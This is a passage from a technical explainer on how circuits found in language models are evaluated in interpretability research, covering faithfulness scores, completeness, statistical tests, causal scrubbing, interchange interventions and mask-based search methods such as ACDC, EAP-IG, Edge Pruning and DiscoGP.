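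The docstring row is evidence against treating hand-found circuits as right answers. The published circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of held-out answers, and three of the four search methods beat it on average. Resampling may be part of the reason, since it gave this circuit much lower scores than mean ablation did in experiments by Miller and colleagues. Docstring pairs make up 294 of the 959 misranked pairs under resampling, and most of these errors choose the worse of two poor circuits.

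### Context distortion

The researchers attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they compute under different conditions than in the intact model. A circuit that is disrupted less by the replacement values than another can get a better score without being a better account of the model.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search experiment, 50 from the pretrained models and 50 from InterpBench. Half the misrankings came from resampling and the rest from mean and zero ablation. Each pair had a loss of at least 0.5 points, and KL divergence misranked it on both the validation and the held-out prompts.

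For each pair, they grouped the ablated connections by the component that receives them. They chose some of these groups at random and gave their connections the values they have when the full model runs on the same prompt. They left the circuits and all the other replacement values unchanged. If this reversed the ranking on the validation prompts, they tried the same groups on the held-out prompts. They made ten attempts at each of five levels, which ranged from restoring 80% of the groups down to 5%.

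In 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resampling, at least one attempt reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. Large restorations worked most often, with 92 cases succeeding at the 80% level, but 60 cases also succeeded at the 5% level. A typical success at the 5% level restored the 17 input connections of a single component.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replacement values, sometimes on very few of them, but weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes. With up to 50 attempts per pair, even a change that worked only 5% of the time would succeed at least once in about 92% of cases, if the attempts were independent. Checking the held-out prompts rules out a fluke of the validation prompts, but it can't show whether restoring other connections would have worked as well. The researchers did not run matched random controls, which would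 test this. It would also help to apply the procedure to pairs that the score ranked correctly. If restoring a few signals reversed those rankings just as easily, the result would show mainly that KL rankings are fragile.

The researchers present restoration as a diagnostic rather than as a new score, because the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute itself.

### What held-out agreement measures

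The study relies on Q to judge which circuit is better, but Q is itself a measure of output faithfulness. The researchers compute it by resampling everything outside the circuit, so context can distort it in the same way as F. They claim only that the scores fail when judged against behaviour, not that they have identified which circuit has the right mechanism.

When F also uses resampling, both numbers come from the same kind of run, so the replacement values can affect both. The disagreement must then come from the different prompts or from the difference between KL divergence and counting matching answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 95% and 5%. The first circuit's KL divergence is 0.0008 and the second's is 0.80, but only the second circuit's top answer matches the model's. The study would count this prompt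 in favour of the second circuit, although the first circuit's probabilities are much closer to the model's. Across a hundred prompts, some apparent misrankings may be cases in which KL divergence ranked the circuits correctly.

The higher rates under mean and zero ablation have another possible explanation. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. If so, F under zero ablation and Q under resampling measure different things about a circuit, and we would expect some disagreement even if neither score were faulty.

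Some evidence suggests that Q responds to the mechanism. Replacing more of a reference circuit's edges generally lowered Q. For IOI, it fell from 99% to 48% when three quarters of the edges were replaced. But in one InterpBench model, circuits with the same share of edges replaced still agreed with the full model on 90% of answers, so a high Q there doesn't require most of the built-in circuit.

The built-in circuit also doesn't always have the highest Q. In nine of the ten InterpBench models, the circuits from edge attribution with integrated gradients agreed with the full model slightly more often, on average, than the circuit that researchers had trained into it. These circuits may still contain the built-in mechanism. The conversion from nodes to edges added many connections that the program does not list, and a search could swap some of them for more useful ones without losing the steps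 that matter. Agreement on answers can't show whether the discovered circuits kept those steps. In InterpBench, researchers know which component holds each of the program's intermediate values, so they can check more directly by testing whether a discovered circuit uses those values in the same way.

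## Tests that go beyond matching outputs

Unlike an InterpBench model, GPT-2 small doesn't come with a list of which component holds which intermediate value. Researchers can still test whether a circuit's internal steps are right by disturbing the model or the circuit in further ways and checking whether the results fit the proposed explanation. The circuit {h₁} from the earlier model is a useful trial case for these tests. That model outputs h₁ + h₂ + h₃, where h₁ and h₂ equal x and h₃ equals −x, so {h₁} matches its output while omitting two active components, h₂ and h₃, that cancel.

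### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues define both criteria by removing parts of the circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference of circuit C, let M be the full model, and let C∖K be the circuit after the experimenter also ablates the set of components K. The circuit is complete if the following gap is small for every subset K of C:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

The paper's example is a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough for the right answer. C₁ alone is faithful. But when K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model still succeeds by using C₂. This large gap shows that C₁ is incomplete. As shown earlier, {h₁} has no gap for any K, so it passes the test even though it omits two thirds of the active components.

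The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. Then they built K greedily, adding whichever component widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. These greedily built sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

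They ran the same test on a cruder circuit without the Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the published circuit's was 0.46 away. Tests on random subsets and whole classes showed that the crude circuit was incomplete. But the greedy search, the toughest version of the test, found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so it gave no reason to prefer the published one.

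Minimality requires that for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other components in the circuit for which this difference is large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K is needed because components can back each other up. If a circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ has no effect unless C₂ is also removed. For most IOI heads, Wang and colleagues let K be the rest of the head's class, though some heads needed a more careful choice. Removing any component then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total. This threshold is low, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

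In the three-component model, {h₁}, {h₂} and the full set of components are different circuits, yet each meets all three criteria. The full set counts as minimal because removing any one component changes the output from x to either 0 or 2x.

In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván make a related objection. In their example, one component, A, does the task alone, and two others always output +1 and −1. The circuit {A, +1} fails the completeness test, but deleting +1 makes it pass, which is strange because the test is meant to detect missing components. This happens because K can be the empty set, in which case the completeness formula reduces to faithfulness. Every unfaithful circuit therefore counts as incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra component.

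Minimality has a similar problem. The circuit with all three components counts as minimal, because removing either constant alone ruins the output. But if a researcher merges the two constants into one node, the circuit is no longer minimal, because removing that node changes nothing. These examples assume zero ablation. Mean ablation would leave both constants unchanged, which would solve the problem here, but not for components that output x and −x, where x varies from prompt to prompt.

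### Statistical tests

Under Wang and colleagues' definitions, the researcher decides how small a gap or how large a difference should be. Shi and colleagues replace that judgement with statistical hypothesis tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. The hypothesis is that the circuit wins on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
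- Independence: if the experimenter removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and assume that the task doesn't need them. The hypothesis is that each of the circuit's own edges has a larger effect than at least 90% of these.

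A circuit passes if the data do not justify rejecting the hypothesis, so passing is easier with less data or a less sensitive test. Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits but did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models compiled with Tracr | Passed | Passed | Passed |
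| Induction, in a small transformer | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". It came closest to the ideal among the circuits that researchers had discovered rather than built.

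Failing the equivalence test is not always serious, because the test measures how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored three logits above the model on half of the prompts and three below on the others would pass. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed edges starting with the least important, and could drop about 20% of the IOI circuit and about half of the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

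Because the ideal tests are demanding, Shi and colleagues added two easier ones that compare a circuit with random circuits. They build each random circuit by sampling paths from the input to the logits until it reaches a chosen size. The candidate passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the model, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of it. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large can easily lack an edge that the task needs.

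The other comparison tests whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model, including the docstring circuit itself. For IOI and greater-than, replacing the circuit's signals with those from matched corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing every signal in the model, but this did not happen under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit, especially with matched prompts.

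The circuit {h₁} passes the equivalence test if ties count as even, since it matches the model on every input. It passes the independence test because the remaining components always sum to zero. But the minimality test would classify h₁ as unnecessary, because removing it changes the output by x, exactly as much as adding the supposedly irrelevant h₂ to the circuit and removing it again. This result warns of a problem but points to the wrong component. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, a random path would seldom include one of the cancelling components, so even this warning would probably not appear.

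### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing needs a statement of what each component represents, as well as the list of components or edges that was enough for the tests so far. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) defines a hypothesis as a graph of the model, a graph of the algorithm that the model supposedly carries out, and a mapping from each step of the algorithm to a component of the model.

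Suppose a model takes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether either condition holds. Component C and the third number are hypothesized to be irrelevant. If this is right, the experimenter can replace A's value on the input (5, 6, 7) with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's value can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once.

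1. Choose a random reference input and start at the model's output.
2. For each relevant component that feeds into the current one, choose another input at random, subject to one condition: the corresponding step of the algorithm must have the same value on both inputs.
3. Move back to that component, treat the newly chosen input as its reference, and repeat until reaching the model's input.
4. For the irrelevant components that feed into the current one, take all the values from a single random input.
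5. Compute the output from this patchwork. Repeat for many reference inputs and compare the average loss with the untouched model's.

In IOI, someone might propose that the S-Inhibition Heads represent only where the repeated name first appeared. Scrubbing could then replace their output with output from any prompt that has the repeated name in the same place, whatever the names were. If the heads also passed on which name was repeated, the replacement would disrupt the answer. Wang and colleagues found that the heads pass on both, with position having the larger effect, so scrubbing should penalise the position-only hypothesis.

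Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if the loss rises to what randomly shuffled labels would give. The hypothesis scored 88% when it included an account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% with an account of the third head instead, and 72% with both. More specific claims have more chances to fail because they allow more replacements, which here came from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

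A score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 from a constant guess based on the share of sequences that are balanced (26%). The percentage is high because the model is very confident, which makes its loss on shuffled labels very large. The scrubbed model may still contain useful information about the brackets, but the score doesn't mean that 72% of the explanation is right.

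The second experiment tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, in which one head marks each token with the token before it and a later head matches on that mark. This account recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction should help. The low score led the researchers to pathways that the account had left out, as a test of mechanism should. They then let the later head compare three consecutive tokens, gave it access to more of the first layer's output, and treated three of the first layer's heads separately, which raised the score to 86%.

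To apply causal scrubbing to {h₁}, take the hypothesis that h₁ carries x and that h₂ and h₃ are irrelevant. The replacement for h₁ comes from an input with the same x, so it changes nothing. If h₂ and h₃ both take their values from one random input, they cancel, as they did under resampling ablation, and the false hypothesis passes. If they take their values from two separate inputs, the output is

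x + x′ − x″

where x′ and x″ are the values of x on those two inputs. The average squared error is then twice the variance of x, and the hypothesis fails.

By default, the algorithm uses one input. Redwood Research chose this because the result would otherwise depend on how the researcher draws the graph, for example on whether an attention layer is one node or one node per head. A researcher can rewrite the hypothesis so that h₂ and h₃ get separate inputs, but has to think to do so. Giving every component a separate input also destroys combinations of values that the model may normally rely on.

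### Good hypotheses that fail and bad ones that pass

Causal scrubbing can be too strict, because it allows a replacement only if the hypothesized algorithm's value is exactly equal on both inputs. If a component represents a continuous quantity, such as the proportion of opening brackets, swapping two nearly equal values would be a sensible test, but causal scrubbing doesn't allow it. Redwood Research finds it inconsistent to require exact equality for swaps but accept hypotheses that recover only part of the performance. One commenter on the post worried that the method makes it too hard for a circuit to count as legitimate. Causal scrubbing can also be slow, because the number of paths back to the input can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Some claims can't be tested if the dataset contains no second input with the right property.

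Causal scrubbing also accepts some false hypotheses. The simplest way to pass is with a vague hypothesis, such as that everything in every component matters, which allows no replacements and so scores 100%. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* examines subtler cases, using small computation graphs with known workings. When the graph computed whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ for positive numbers, a hypothesis that it computed whether x₀ > x₁ got a perfect score. The two comparisons always give the same result for these inputs, but the hypothesis misses the step of taking reciprocals. A more detailed hypothesis, with a node for each step, would be easier to refute.

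The same study found that scrubbing works well when hypotheses are specific. The researchers used a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, as expected, because the graph adds them to each other first. Loss was larger for hypotheses with more incorrect steps.

A more worrying error can occur because causal scrubbing compares averages. Suppose a model's loss is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, and scrubbing swaps the two. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about every input. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports false hypotheses that passed through this kind of cancellation, mostly when the original model was making errors. Scrubbing can't lower a perfect model's loss on any input, so there is nothing to offset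 the increases.

Comparing the losses input by input would catch this. In the discussion of that study, one of the method's developers objected that this comparison would also penalise a hypothesis for failing to reproduce random noise, which nobody needs to explain. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why a model does well on average, but for internal faithfulness it matters which inputs the model gets wrong. Another suggestion from the same discussion is to use the most damaging replacements the hypothesis allows instead of random ones.

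Redwood Research describes two more ways for a wrong account to pass. Leaving out components that oppose the behaviour, such as the Negative Name Movers, can make the scrubbed model perform too well, which can hide the fact that something useful is also missing. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In the earlier pronoun prompts, where the two names always had opposite genders, "the gender of the first name" and "the opposite of the second name's gender" would allow the same swaps.

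### Interchange interventions

Unlike causal scrubbing, which makes changes that should preserve the behaviour, an interchange intervention makes a change that should alter the output in a predictable way. As in the training of the InterpBench models, researchers replace one component's value with the value it has on a second prompt (the source prompt), and do the same for the corresponding step of the proposed algorithm. If the algorithm is right, its output should match the model's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs match.

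Suppose the algorithm completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by recording whether the first or second name is repeated, then outputting the other name. Here it records "second" and outputs "Mary". A source prompt such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to" repeats the first name, so replacing the original record with the source prompt's record makes the algorithm output "John". If certain heads in GPT-2 small hold this record, replacing their outputs with those from the source prompt should make the model prefer "John" as well.

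Wang and colleagues tested what information the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads pass on, which an output score for the whole circuit can't show. They replaced these heads' outputs with values from sentences with different position information. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Using sentences with different names in the same positions reduced it by less than 8% as much. This is good evidence that these heads carry the position of the repeated name rather than its identity.

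Interchange interventions come from a more general theory, causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) proposes as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a model if intervening on the model and then translating its values into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it. The comparison covers intermediate values as well as outputs, and the strict form of the theory requires them to match under every possible intervention.

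Experiments usually check much less. They overwrite only the components that the algorithm mentions, and they compare only the final outputs. The circuit {h₁} passes such an experiment. If the algorithm has one intermediate value, x, located in h₁, then overwriting h₁ with x′ gives

x′ + x − x = x′

as the algorithm predicts. Placing the value in h₂ works equally well. To expose the mistake, the experimenter has to overwrite a component that the algorithm leaves out. Overwriting h₂ alone changes the output to x′, although according to the algorithm h₂ is irrelevant and the output should still be x. The strict theory includes this intervention, and Gupta and colleagues added a check of this kind when they trained the InterpBench models.

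Comparing only final outputs also can't show that a step in the algorithm is missing from the model if that step never affects the algorithm's output.

The experimenter also has to choose the algorithm and guess where the model represents its values. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because an experimenter who tests the wrong guesses may miss the structure that is there. Low accuracy therefore counts against one proposed location, but the model might still run the same algorithm somewhere else.

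### How flexible the mapping may be

Researchers can train a mapping to locate the algorithm's values in the model's activations, rather than guessing where they are. They usually restrict this mapping to linear functions, so that each value corresponds to certain directions in activation space. This restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode information along such directions. If a model encodes some information non-linearly, a linear mapping could miss it.

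*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that without the restriction, arbitrarily complex mappings can always align a model with an algorithm perfectly, under assumptions the paper describes as reasonable. In its experiments, non-linear mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing.

This is possible because activations can retain most of the information about the input even when the model does nothing useful with it. A flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from that information, then write back whatever activation produces the required output. The test then succeeds even though the mapping did the computation instead of the model.

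According to the study, the problem goes away if, for instance, the mapping must be linear. But then the result depends on an assumption about how models encode information, which is the dilemma in the study's title. Restricting the mapping may still be the better choice in practice, because almost any algorithm would pass with an unrestricted one. But the restriction doesn't make the answer unique. Méloux and colleagues assigned the algorithm's values directly to groups of neurons, without a learned non-linear mapping, and still found incompatible algorithms that passed perfectly in the same small network.

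Running the same test on a randomly initialised copy of the model would help show how much of the success comes from the mapping. If the trained model scores 95% and the random one 85%, the mapping probably accounts for most of the success. A large difference would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the trained model uses this algorithm, because the model may only have organised its activations in a way that makes them easier to map.

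### Perturbing a replacement model

When researchers trace a circuit through a cross-layer transcoder, they get an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each of the substitute's units influences later units and the output on a given prompt. The graph describes the substitute, so someone has to check whether the original model works the same way. In this setting, researchers use "mechanistic faithfulness" for agreement between the mechanisms of the two models. (Bushnaq and colleagues use the same phrase for a condition on ablating parts of a network's weights.)

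A perturbation can test this agreement. Suppose the original model computes a = x, then b = a, and outputs b, while the substitute computes both a and b directly from x. Their intermediate values and outputs are the same on every input. But adding 1 to a raises the original model's output by 1 and leaves the substitute's output unchanged. The transcoder described earlier made this kind of error when it turned a chain of steps into a sum of single steps.

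Comparing effects on later activations as well as on the output makes the test more sensitive, because it can show where the two models start to diverge. The test can expose the cancelling components only if the experimenter also perturbs parts of the model that the graph omits. If a graph contains only h₁, adding 1 to h₁ has the same effect in the graph and in the model, but adding 1 to h₂ changes the model's output and nothing in the graph.

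### Why none of these tests is standard

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, argues that progress is hard to measure because most studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundation. The *MIB* benchmark has since given researchers a common way to score circuits by their outputs, but there is no comparable benchmark for the stricter tests.

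The most informative tests are hard to apply widely because they need an explanation as well as a circuit. An automated search returns only a list of edges, with no account of what they represent. Someone has to write that account before running an interchange intervention or using causal scrubbing to test more than which connections matter. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each of their circuits. Doing this by hand would take too long for a benchmark that compares many search methods across many tasks and circuit sizes. Completeness and the statistical tests don't need an explanation, but {h₁} passes or fails them for the wrong reason.

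The results are also hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote a few months after its publication that he had been wrong to think he knew what its percentages meant. He found it plausible that existing explanations were good enough for AI alignment work, but also that they were so incomplete as to be basically useless for it.

In a later comment on the same post, he said few people had built on the method because it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers don't pay much attention to whether their explanations are faithful. Another commenter replied that people had used it with reasonable success on very small models, and that an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. The same commenter agreed that low scores were part of the reason the method hadn't been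 used more.

Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after these experiments, partly because of the results. Shlegeris now thinks that very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size are infeasible, and that researchers should judge their methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. The published experiments don't establish that such explanations are infeasible. They covered two small models, and in one of them a better hypothesis raised the score from 35% to 86%. Practical success also wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model's internals, because a method can reliably control a model's output even if its account of where the answer comes from is wrong, as happened with the patch through a dormant pathway.

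## Optimising the score directly, and what the optimiser exploits

The stricter tests need a written explanation or a lot of computation, so most automated searches choose a circuit only by its effect on the model's outputs. Some methods estimate how much each edge matters and keep the most important ones. Others train switches to maximise the whole circuit's score. Trained switches often produce smaller circuits with better scores, but these circuits may score well without computing the answer as the model does.

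### Selecting edges by their individual effects

Conmy and colleagues call their greedy search ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. The user chooses a graph, a task and a threshold. ACDC works back from the output, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt and measuring how much the output changes. If the change is below the threshold, the edge stays ablated for the rest of the search. Each test takes place in a network that already lacks some edges, so the result can depend on the order in which edges are tested. The search is also slow, because the number of steps grows with the number of edges. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has about 3.9 million edges, roughly 120 times as many as GPT-2 small.

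*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaces this search with a calculation called edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of an edge from node u to node v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The gradient ∇ᵥL is how fast the loss changes as v's input changes. The product estimates how much corrupting the edge would raise the loss. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run are enough to score all the edges, and the method keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

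EAP's estimates of edge effects are rough. Makou and colleagues cite an R² of about 0.27 between these estimates and exact patching on the docstring task, although EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. They explain that the ranking of the edges matters more than the exact size of their effects.

EAP can't use KL divergence as its loss. The KL divergence between the unmodified model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. Under other losses, an individual edge that matters can also score zero. Suppose an edge carries the number 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss falls by 1 as this number rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Corrupting the edge would raise the loss by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero.

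Hanna and colleagues developed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to fix this. It averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1 to m

where s and s′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. They use m = 5. If the edge in the example changes in step with the blend, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first value and 0 at the others, which averages to −0.2, so the score is (0 − 3) × (−0.2), or 0.6. This is still below the true effect of 1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

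On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits on the greater-than task and at least 0.2 on the task of naming a capital city's country. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 faithfulness when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. On the category task ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence beat exact patching. Hanna and colleagues treat this result with caution, because the circuit may have scored well by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

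### How to train a switch

A learned mask has a switch for each node or edge, set to 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it. Gradient descent can't train these switches directly, because it relies on how small changes affect the score, and a switch that can only be 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* solves this with noisy switches that can be partly open. Each switch has a trainable number, log α. At each training step, the method adds random noise to log α, converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The switch can therefore be exactly 0, exactly 1, or in between, where a small change in log α affects the loss. If log α is −3, for example, the switch is exactly 0 about 71% of the time. A switch at 0.3 passes on 30% of the edge's clean signal and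 70% of its corrupted signal. After training, the method rounds every switch to 0 or 1.

The alternative is a straight-through estimator. The network runs with every switch at 0 or 1, but the gradients are calculated as if each switch changed smoothly. This makes the gradients slightly wrong, but each component is fully on or fully off during training, as in the final circuit.

With either kind of switch, training minimises an objective of the form

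error + c · size

where the error is the task loss or the KL divergence from the full model, and c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. This objective takes account of interactions between edges, which EAP's separate scores ignore. But it can also favour a wrong circuit over the right one. In the three-component model that outputs h₁ + h₂ + h₃, with h₁ and h₂ equal to x and h₃ equal to −x, the circuit {h₁} and the full set both reproduce the output exactly under mean ablation. Since {h₁} is a third of the size, a search that minimises this objective will prefer it for any positive c (or {h₂}, which does equally well). ACDC would keep all three components if its threshold were low enough, because removing any one of them from the full model changes the output.

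ACDC isn't reliable in general, because if two components duplicate each other and either one is enough, it drops whichever it tests first. But it tests one removal at a time and doesn't search for combinations of removals whose effects cancel. A mask trained on the whole circuit's score can find such combinations whenever they make the circuit smaller.

### Edge Pruning and its numbers

Edge Pruning minimises KL divergence from the full model and uses resampling ablation. Its developers compared it with ACDC and EAP on 30 IOI templates in GPT-2 small, removing 96.6% of the edges with each method.

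| Method | KL with 200 examples | Time | KL with 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so ACDC's circuit did worse than chance. In other IOI results, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness and performance with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the full reference circuits of two Tracr models, including X-Proportion.

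The table is somewhat biased towards Edge Pruning because it reports KL divergence, which Edge Pruning minimises and EAP cannot use. The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the advantage, though, since Edge Pruning's circuits were found on separate training prompts and also had larger logit differences on the test prompts. But the comparison did not include EAP-IG, and in *MIB* a learned mask was no better than EAP-IG at matching the model.

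The researchers then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B on a task where the model evaluates Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True". When the prompt contained instructions, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit and the model gave the same answer on 90% of prompts. If every answer was either "True" or "False", these figures imply that the circuit disagreed with the model on about 8% of the prompts the model got right and 20% of those it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where circuits reproduced the model's mistakes less reliably than its correct answers. The Edge Pruning researchers could interpret only a small region of the CodeLlama circuit.

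They also tried to check more than the output, using a test they call edge faithfulness. They removed each of the circuit's edges from the full model and, separately, from the circuit, and measured both effects by KL divergence. Every circuit edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects increased together almost linearly. This is useful evidence that the circuit's edges are real. But the test doesn't remove any edges outside the circuit, so {h₁} would pass it perfectly. Removing h₁ changes the output from x to 0 in both the model and the circuit.

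Training the switches from 12 random starting points gave circuits with very similar sizes and scores but different edges. Most pairs of circuits had an edge overlap between 0.5 and 0.7. Some of this variation may come from interchangeable edges, as in the experiments by Makou and colleagues, but the score can't show whether the edges are interchangeable or the circuits work differently. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* warns that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent the computation.

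### DiscoGP and the case for zero ablation

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, put completeness into the objective as well. Their method, DiscoGP, trains straight-through switches on individual weights as well as on edges, and minimises

L_faith + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

L_faith is small if the circuit gives a high probability to the full model's answer. L_complete is small if the model without the circuit spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. L_sparse is the share of weights and edges that the circuit keeps. The two λs set the balance between these three terms.

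DiscoGP deletes the parts of the model it leaves out of a circuit, which amounts to zero ablation. The table shows the accuracy of the circuits for GPT-2 small. Agreement means choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself", and the factual questions are about things like a country's capital.

| Task | ACDC: accuracy | ACDC: edges kept | DiscoGP: accuracy | DiscoGP: edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
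| Agreement | 85.2% | 3.02% | 98.0% | 2.98% |
| IOI | 51.6% | 2.45% | 100% | 2.03% |
| Factual questions | 0.1% | 2.55% | 98.5% | 2.09% |

DiscoGP's circuits also kept less than 4% of the weights, while ACDC removes only edges. Yu and colleagues conclude that methods based on patching miss essential parts of the model. They argue that patching is too lenient, because the replacement values are nearly the same as the originals. On IOI, the signal along an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with its resampled replacement and 0.943 with its mean, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

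That similarity doesn't show that the replacements reveal the answer. Two prompts that differ by one name share their grammar, positions and subject matter, so most of the signal should be the same. The small remaining part would reveal the answer only if it still identified the right name, and a corrupted prompt made for the purpose removes that information. The replacements do preserve the general setting of the task, as Miller and colleagues pointed out, and a circuit from ACDC relies on it. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to supply information that the replacements provided during the search. The 51.6% therefore shows that ACDC's circuit can't run on its own, but not that it is wrong about how the model tells the two names apart.

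Zero ablation may also explain why DiscoGP kept every MLP layer in its IOI circuit. This method removes even a constant output, so a layer that only adds a constant, and has nothing to do with names, would have to stay in the circuit if later components depend on that constant. Yu and colleagues take the result as a sign that earlier studies neglected the MLP layers. They may be partly right, since the circuit Wang and colleagues published covers only attention heads.

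The completeness term has a similar ambiguity. Removing components the model needs for every task also pushes its answers towards chance, so the term can reward a mask for including them. On IOI, the term hardly distinguished the methods. The model was 49.2% accurate without DiscoGP's circuit and 50.6% accurate without ACDC's much worse circuit, both close to chance.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

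Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied a learned mask to models they had designed to be easier to analyse. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single entry of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

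They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that gave every node a number between −1 and 1, and kept the nodes whose numbers were positive. They used straight-through gradients to minimise the task loss plus c times the number of nodes kept. At their initial tuning value of c, 0.0001, keeping a node improved this objective only if it lowered the task loss by more than 0.0001. They fixed each removed node at its mean activation over the training data, at every position in the prompt.

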